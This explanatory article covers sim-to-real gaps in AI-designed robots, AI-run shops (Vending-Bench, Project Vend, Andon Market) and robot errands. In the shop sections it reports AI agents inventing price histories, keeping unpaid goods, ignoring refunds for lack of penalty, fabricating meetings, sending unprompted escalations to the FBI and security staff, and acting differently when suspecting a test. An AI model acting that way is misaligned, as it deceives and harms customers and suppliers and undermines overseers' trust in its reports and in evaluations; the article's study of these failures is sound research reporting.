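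In *RoboBuilder*, by Nehme, Nam and colleagues at MIT (2026), four coding agents designed small robots to cross obstacles. The agents, language models that write and run programs, were Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. People assembled 135 robots by hand and tested them, which took an estimated 240 hours.

### Ten obstacles and one box of parts

The ten obstacles include a ramp, a wall, a gap, a seesaw, a narrow bridge and a rope the robot must hang from. Each has three levels of difficulty, so each agent has 30 tasks. The agents could use about 3,000 plastic pieces of 132 types, including bricks, beams, gears, wheels and motors. By a rough count, these pieces allow 10⁶⁸ different 25-piece machines, and the median successful design had 114 pieces.

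The agent also wrote the robot's program, a fixed list of timed motor commands. The robot has no sensors, so it cannot correct small errors the way a walking robot or a racing drone can.

An agent had 30 simulations to find a design that crossed an obstacle. If it failed, it got 30 more and could add one 3D-printed part of its own design, in up to four copies. To pass, the simulated robot had to reach the goal in time and stay upright there for five seconds. It had to do this from the normal start, from a start one millimeter to the side, and with its commands delayed by 50 milliseconds. Another program checked that the pieces would fit together and that the box contained enough of them.

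Nehme and colleagues define the gap between simulation and reality as the probability that a design fails for real, given that it passed in simulation:

Δ = Pr(Y = 0 | V = 1)

Here V is 1 if the design passes in simulation, and Y is 1 if the built robot crosses the real course. If 100 designs pass and 30 of the robots built from them fail to cross, the gap is 0.3. Designs that fail in simulation don't count toward the gap, so a simulator that rejected almost everything could have a tiny gap and still be useless.

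### None of the first 15 robots crossed

The first simulator used public data for the parts, and estimates where no data existed. The team built all 15 designs that passed in it and ran them 44 times in total, but none crossed its obstacle, so the gap was 1, the worst possible value. Tires gripped the boards less than they did in the simulator. Long frames sagged and their joints pulled apart, gears moved out of mesh, and loads shifted on slopes.

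Opus 5.5 then had to correct the simulator. It asked for simple measurements, which people made with the actual parts. For example, they tilted a course board until a brick began to slide, which happened at 23 degrees. The tangent of that angle gives the friction coefficient, about 0.42. They also hung beams from a joint to measure how firmly a friction pin held it. The pin resisted a torque of about 4.5 newton-millimeters, whereas the value in the simulator was 24.5. A 10-gram weight hanging five centimeters from the real pin would turn it, but in the simulator the weight would have had to hang about 25 centimeters away.

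Adjusting the simulator's parameters could not make a simulated joint break, because the simulator did not model breakage. Opus 5.5 compared videos of the real runs with the simulations, moment by moment, and added the missing effects. One robot's battery box had come off on a steep ramp, so Opus 5.5 allowed simulated joints between bricks to peel apart or release under too much force. Another robot's motor had whined while its wheels stood still, so Opus 5.5 allowed loosely mounted gears to slip. It also allowed chains to skip teeth and made the supply voltage drop under load. Opus 5.5 fitted these changes to one set of videos and kept them only if they also held up on a separate validation set.

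The corrected simulator gave the right outcome for 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of the 10 in the validation set. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the validation runs were used in deciding which changes to keep. It was right about 20 of the 22 designs from the first round, but a simulator that rejected every design would have been right about at least 15 of them.

### Why a changing body is harder to simulate

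System identification sets a simulator's parameters from measurements, usually for one fixed machine. In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) also had a coding agent correct a simulator after each real trial, but always for the same two-armed robot. After five trials per task, or about 10 minutes of robot time, the agent's programs succeeded in 26 of 30 tests of moving plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. In *Vid2Sid*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to adjust a simulated finger and soft tentacle until they moved like the real ones on video. They warn that different settings can look alike on video, as with the block that may be heavy or rough.

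Such a mix-up may be harmless for a fixed robot, because two errors that cancel out will usually keep doing so in similar tasks. A new body can upset the balance. Suppose that a small car drives only its rear wheels. It can climb a slope of angle α without slipping, roughly, as long as

tan α ≤ μs

where μ is the grip of the tires and s is the share of the car's weight on the driven wheels. If the true values are 0.4 and 0.6, the limit is 13.5 degrees. A simulator that has them the wrong way round, with a grip of 0.6 and a share of 0.4, gives exactly the same limit. Now an agent redesigns the car to drive all four wheels, so s becomes 1 in both. The simulated car can climb 31 degrees, but the real one slips at 22. On a 25-degree ramp, the new design would pass in simulation and fail for real.

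Sometimes no single simulator setting works for every robot design. In *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019), Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues built small robots from silicone cubes, some of which inflated and deflated to make the robot crawl. They compared nine designs with their simulations. The two that traveled farthest in simulation also traveled farthest in reality, but in the opposite direction, because the simulated robots pushed themselves along and the real ones pulled. They then tried many pairs of friction coefficients, and later a finer model of the contact surface, but never found a pair that made all nine simulated robots move in the right direction. The simulator calculated friction only from how hard a surface pressed down, but real friction also depends on the area of contact, which differed between designs.

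The size of the simulation error can also vary with the machine's body. Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, built 16 flapping wings, 13 of which an evolutionary algorithm had designed in simulation. Real lift roughly matched or exceeded simulated lift for most of the smaller, simpler wings but fell far short for the larger, more complex ones. The wing with the highest simulated lift, 13.9 grams, produced only 4.4 grams in reality. The wing with the highest real lift produced 10.1 grams, more than twice as much, although its simulated lift was only 2.9 grams.

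Physical trials are also harder to fit into the search. As *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) points out, a new program can run on an existing robot, but very few robots can change their shape. Someone has to build each new body, which takes about 80 minutes for a 114-piece robot at the rate Nehme and colleagues measured. Building by hand also introduces errors. *Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* (2020) lists assembly mistakes, differences in weight and uneven motor quality among the reasons its robots moved differently from their simulations.

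### How many simulated passes held

With the corrected simulator, the four agents found passing designs for 86 of their 120 tasks. Random search and a genetic algorithm, given the same parts and the same 30 simulations per task, found none. People then built and tested all 86 designs:

| Level | Tasks | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real course | Share of passes that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
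| 1 (easiest) | 40 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| All | 120 | 86 | 57 | 66% |

The gap between simulation and reality had fallen from 1 to 0.34, though the two figures come from different designs. With 86 robots, the 95% confidence interval for the share that passed in simulation and also worked when built is about 56 to 75%. At the hardest level, the agents produced a robot that worked in the real world for only 8 of the 40 tasks.

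Most of the robots that failed got stuck at a step, edge or wall, fell off, tipped over or ended up hanging under the rope. Some of the causes, such as a lopsided frame or gears assembled too tightly, would not appear in a simulation of a perfectly built robot. Model exploitation probably contributed too, since the agents kept changing their designs until one passed in simulation. The robots that crossed also tended to have fewer pieces, which fits the results for wings, although harder obstacles may simply need bigger machines.

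Opus 5.5 designed the most robots that passed in simulation, but GPT-6 Astra designed the most that also worked when built. Of Opus 5.5's 24 passing robots, 15 worked, compared with 17 of GPT-6 Astra's 23. Each agent attempted each task only once, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The physical test was more lenient in one respect, because each robot had up to three tries and needed to succeed only once, whereas the simulated robot had to succeed from all three starts. A robot that crosses half the time would have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of crossing at least once in three tries. This made little difference at levels 1 and 2, where 68% of individual tries and 73% of designs succeeded.

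The team did not build the designs that failed these tasks in simulation, so nobody knows how many would have worked. There is some evidence from another task, in which each agent had 300 simulations to design a single robot for all ten level-1 obstacles. People ran the four robots on every real course, including those the robots had failed in simulation. The robots from Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each crossed five obstacles in simulation and six in reality, so the corrected simulator was too strict in some places as well as too generous in others.

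### Redesigning after a filmed failure

*Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) describes another project in which language models designed robots, in this case with bending, tentacle-like arms. People built three of the robots, which could do real tasks such as grasping, although a significant gap between simulation and reality remained. Nehme and colleagues went further by returning each failure at levels 1 and 2 to the agent that had designed the robot.

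The agent received the videos and had to record what went wrong, when, and in which part. It could then change its own copy of the simulator. The change could involve at most two existing parameters, one new parameter and 150 lines of code. A checking program accepted the change only if the old design now failed in simulation as it had in reality. The agent then looked for a new design that passed both the usual test and at least three of five simulations with varied motor strength, timing and any physical values the agent was unsure of. People then built and tested the new design.

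One of Opus 5.5's robots had spoked wheels that carried it over a row of bumps in simulation. On the real bumps, the wheels spun in place. After watching a video of the real test, Opus 5.5 lowered the simulated friction coefficient between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot got stuck too. It then replaced the wheels with rotating legs driven by a slow, powerful worm gear, and the new robot crossed the real course.

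After one round of revisions, failures fell from 18 to 5, and the share of machines that passed in simulation and also passed when built rose from 73% to 93%. When a robot had failed partway across, the agents usually replaced its mechanism, and all seven robots redesigned this way crossed. When a robot had barely started, the agents usually adjusted the same machine, and five of the seven adjusted robots crossed.

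The videos may have helped less than this suggests, because a second attempt would often have succeeded without them. If new designs had crossed at the same 73% rate as the first ones, they would have fixed about 13 of the 18 failures, the same number the agents fixed. But the obstacles that the first designs failed to cross were probably harder than average, so redesigns made without the videos might have done worse. The team did not test such redesigns or measure how much the changes to the simulator helped.

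Hu and colleagues made a comparison of that kind for their fixed robot, using a second simulator in place of the real world. On the barcode tasks, their agent succeeded 85% of the time when it corrected its simulator and tested possible repairs in it, and 58% when it repaired its programs directly from the failed trials. Returning to simulation after a failure can therefore help, at least when the body stays the same.

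The agents in *RoboBuilder* redesigned each robot for the same course on which they had watched it fail, so the 93% figure measures recovery from a known failure rather than success on a new obstacle. Nobody checked the individual simulator corrections against other filmed runs, and the lower friction that explained one robot's spinning wheels could be wrong for another robot on the same bumps. The team also left out level 3, where 11 of the 19 robots had failed.

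## Language models running a shop and a household robot

The coding agents in *RoboBuilder* finished their work before the robots ran. Language models can also do ongoing jobs, in which each decision affects the next day's problems, although most of what they know about such work comes from text. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has had them run a simulated shop, several real shops and a small wheeled robot.

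### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The model could search the web, email wholesalers and keep notes. It also gave written instructions to a second agent that stocked the machine, set prices and collected cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the model could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the model's final net worth, which included unsold stock at its wholesale price.

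GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the wholesalers' replies using information about real suppliers. A formula stood in for the customers. GPT-4o chose typical daily sales, a reference price and a price elasticity for each product, and the simulator then computed roughly

units sold = base sales × price factor × day, month and weather factors × variety factor

plus some random noise. With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, a price 20% above the reference cuts sales by about 30%. Nothing in the formula allows a customer to haggle, complain or ask for something that isn't in the machine.

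Some of the results, with five runs per model:

| Shopkeeper | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Starting with $500, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made an average profit of $1,718 and the human made $344. The human baseline is weak because it comes from one person who worked for five hours with no prior knowledge of the task.

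Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. Failures usually began with a small mistake about a delivery. The model tried to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date, before the goods had arrived, and then treated the resulting error as a crisis. A person could have recovered by checking the stock again later that day. In its shortest run, the model declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee continued, wrote an email to the FBI reporting a financial crime.

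### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Andon Labs employees stocked the shop and acted as the wholesalers, and customers wrote to Claudius on Slack. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*.

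The steepest drop came from metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. When one of them questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of the customers, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

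Many of these losses began with a conversation. Customers in Vending-Bench never spoke, so no one could have predicted these losses from its results. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. After a real employee pointed this out, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then logged a meeting with security that had never happened, explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke and returned to normal.

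Anthropic does not know what triggered this. Such a mistake may be easier to make because language models learn mostly from text written by people, who have bodies, but that is only a guess.

### Why the two results are hard to compare

The two results do not measure how any one policy's performance differs between simulation and the real world, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the simulated profit and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with different tools and instructions, made the real loss. The simulated figure is an average of five runs, while the real one comes from a single run. The real shop was also partly staged, since Andon Labs employees acted as its wholesalers.

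The customers were also unusual, because Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Ordinary office workers would probably have cost it less money. The shop's loss is therefore better evidence of a weakness that did not appear in the simulation than of how much a typical shop would lose.

### Newer models in both settings

The second phase, described in Anthropic's December report *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Weekly losses largely disappeared, but Anthropic had also improved the tools, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the models. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. One of the most effective changes was making it check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers.

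A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents were also about to agree to sell onions for delivery in January at a price fixed in advance when an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters testing another machine talked it into giving away its entire inventory.

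Andon Labs had installed seven real machines by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It used what it learned from real machines to build a harder simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can.

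In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

Some of the simulated profit may come from conduct that could lose a real shop its customers and suppliers or lead to legal action, consequences that the simulator leaves out. In a competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5 ignored refund requests in one run, reasoning that there was no clear penalty for doing so. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In the September tests, Andon Labs found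 that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when negotiating with suppliers and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

A language model may also have read about the simulator it is in. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base sales figure. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and finished 12th. If it was cautious because it suspected a test, its score is a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

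### A shop with rent and employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, a budget of $100,000 and two human employees. Luna was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to the Polish report *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (Spider's Web, 2026). Luna hired the builders and interviewed the staff. It also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff restroom, then put them on sale. Its scheduling errors closed the shop for several days.

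The shop soon lost about $13,000, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site bzh.life. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about $250 a day, compared with the $2 daily fee in the simulation. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written. A visitor's account on Slashdot in September described a shop with no customers that was still losing money quickly.

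It is hard to tell how much the model contributed to the San Francisco shop's losses, because shops with human managers often lose money at first too, and there is no comparable human-run shop. Andon Labs also gave an agent a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that business was booming after two weeks. That is a short trial, but it suggests that the San Francisco losses may not be typical.

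### A robot that delivers butter

A shopkeeping agent can leave physical work to people. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could direct a robot through a household errand. The small robot was built on the base of a robot vacuum and had a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The model chose simple actions, such as driving a set distance, turning, going to a point on a map, taking a photograph or sending a message. The robot's own software handled steering and obstacle avoidance, so the test measured planning and judgment rather than motor control.

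The researchers divided the errand into five parts and also tested it as a whole. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people controlled the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout of the building in advance.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Identify the bag that probably contains butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
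| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 meters | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Complete the whole errand in 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for robotics, averaged only 27%, less than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

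Many of the failures were spatial. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly guessed which bag held the butter and tried to get a closer look. It turned 45 degrees to the right, then 90 degrees to the left twice, and ended up facing well away from the bags. It reported that it was lost and gave up. On the way to the kitchen, models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the target, even though walls were in the way. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% on that task to luck, because its failed attempts happened to move the robot around the corner.

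Telling the models a fact did not always prevent a physical mistake. They tried to drive the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. They then avoided stairs they recognized, but often mistook stairs for ramps. In one case, a model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and the robot went off the edge.

The scores are rough because each task was attempted only five times, with one robot in one building. A failure could also reflect reasonable caution, as when Claude looked for more evidence before choosing a bag.

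### Later robot tests

Models have since become much better at directing robots, though mainly at the parts of tasks that do not require precise contact. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models write programs to control a simulated humanoid. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that all nine earned full marks for moving through a warehouse. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts at ten kinds of task. But no model put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials the models placed only five dishes in the rack.

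The earlier GPT-6 Astra can also control real arms directly by specifying where the gripper should go, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, but it has to pause for seconds between movements. With two real arms, it put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but succeeded in only 2 of 20 at a more delicate task, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*. In a kitchen new to the robot, it directed a humanoid to fetch medicine from a drawer and throw away spoiled milk. The researchers have shown only two such errands, both in one laboratory kitchen.

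Longer tasks leave more room for error. On LADDER, a robotics test from NVIDIA and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, the best models complete about a third of tasks with eight to ten steps, according to Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*. If a task had nine steps and each succeeded or failed independently, a success rate of about 89% per step would produce that result.

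Better control software can improve results without a new model. In one test, GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at first, and in all 10 after a change let it send several commands at once and adjust their speed. Laurente-Ticong reports that the median time also fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

### Does office work have a sim-to-real gap?

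In November 2026, Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI applied the idea of a sim-to-real gap to office work. He argues that AI has advanced fastest where training can closely reproduce the real task. Go has the same rules in practice games and against a human champion, and a programming language works the same way in training and in use. In mathematics, the program Lean can check a proof automatically, whether the problem is an exercise or a famous open question.

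Most other professions involve people and the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. Companies must instead pay people to produce training data or let an imperfect system learn on the job, and both are slower. He therefore doubts that AI agents will take over finance, law or architecture in 2027 as they did software engineering in 2026.

Project Vend fits this argument well, since so many of its losses came from customers' requests. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* gives a simpler example from Fetch Robotics, a warehouse robot company. The company's simulation assumed that workers would always go to the nearest robot. Real workers did not, and this small error had a huge effect on performance.

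The strongest evidence against Lee comes from document-based work. GDPval, an OpenAI test, covers fields such as social work, real estate and mechanical engineering. A model receives a document describing a task and must produce another. The best score rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year. Models are also getting better at using ordinary office software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

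Lee acknowledges the GDPval gains but is skeptical, because nearly every office job also involves dealing with people. That is a good reason not to treat an 85% score as proof that a model can do 85% of a job. It is a weaker reason to expect little change, because a model that handles the documents could take over much of the work and leave the conversations to people.

Document work may also be further from solved than GDPval suggests. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents handle 50 professional tax assignments and must find problems in client records that the client may have missed. The best model meets 95% of the grading criteria in only 10.8% of attempts. A tax return with one serious error can be worthless to a client, so this stricter standard may be closer to what the job requires.

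Some progress does not depend on simulating the job. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra mainly for using computers, yet it could also control robot arms. Claudius became a better shopkeeper although Anthropic had not trained a model specifically for shopkeeping. These cases weaken the link between what companies can simulate and what models can learn to do. But as Lee would expect, Astra still had trouble with precise contact, and Claudius with persuasive customers.

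Unlike hammers and floors, people also change their behavior in response to the agent. Anthropic's employees eventually tired of asking Claudius for discounts and moved on to other tricks. A simulator that perfectly reproduced their first month of messages would have missed later ones, such as a request to buy onions in January.
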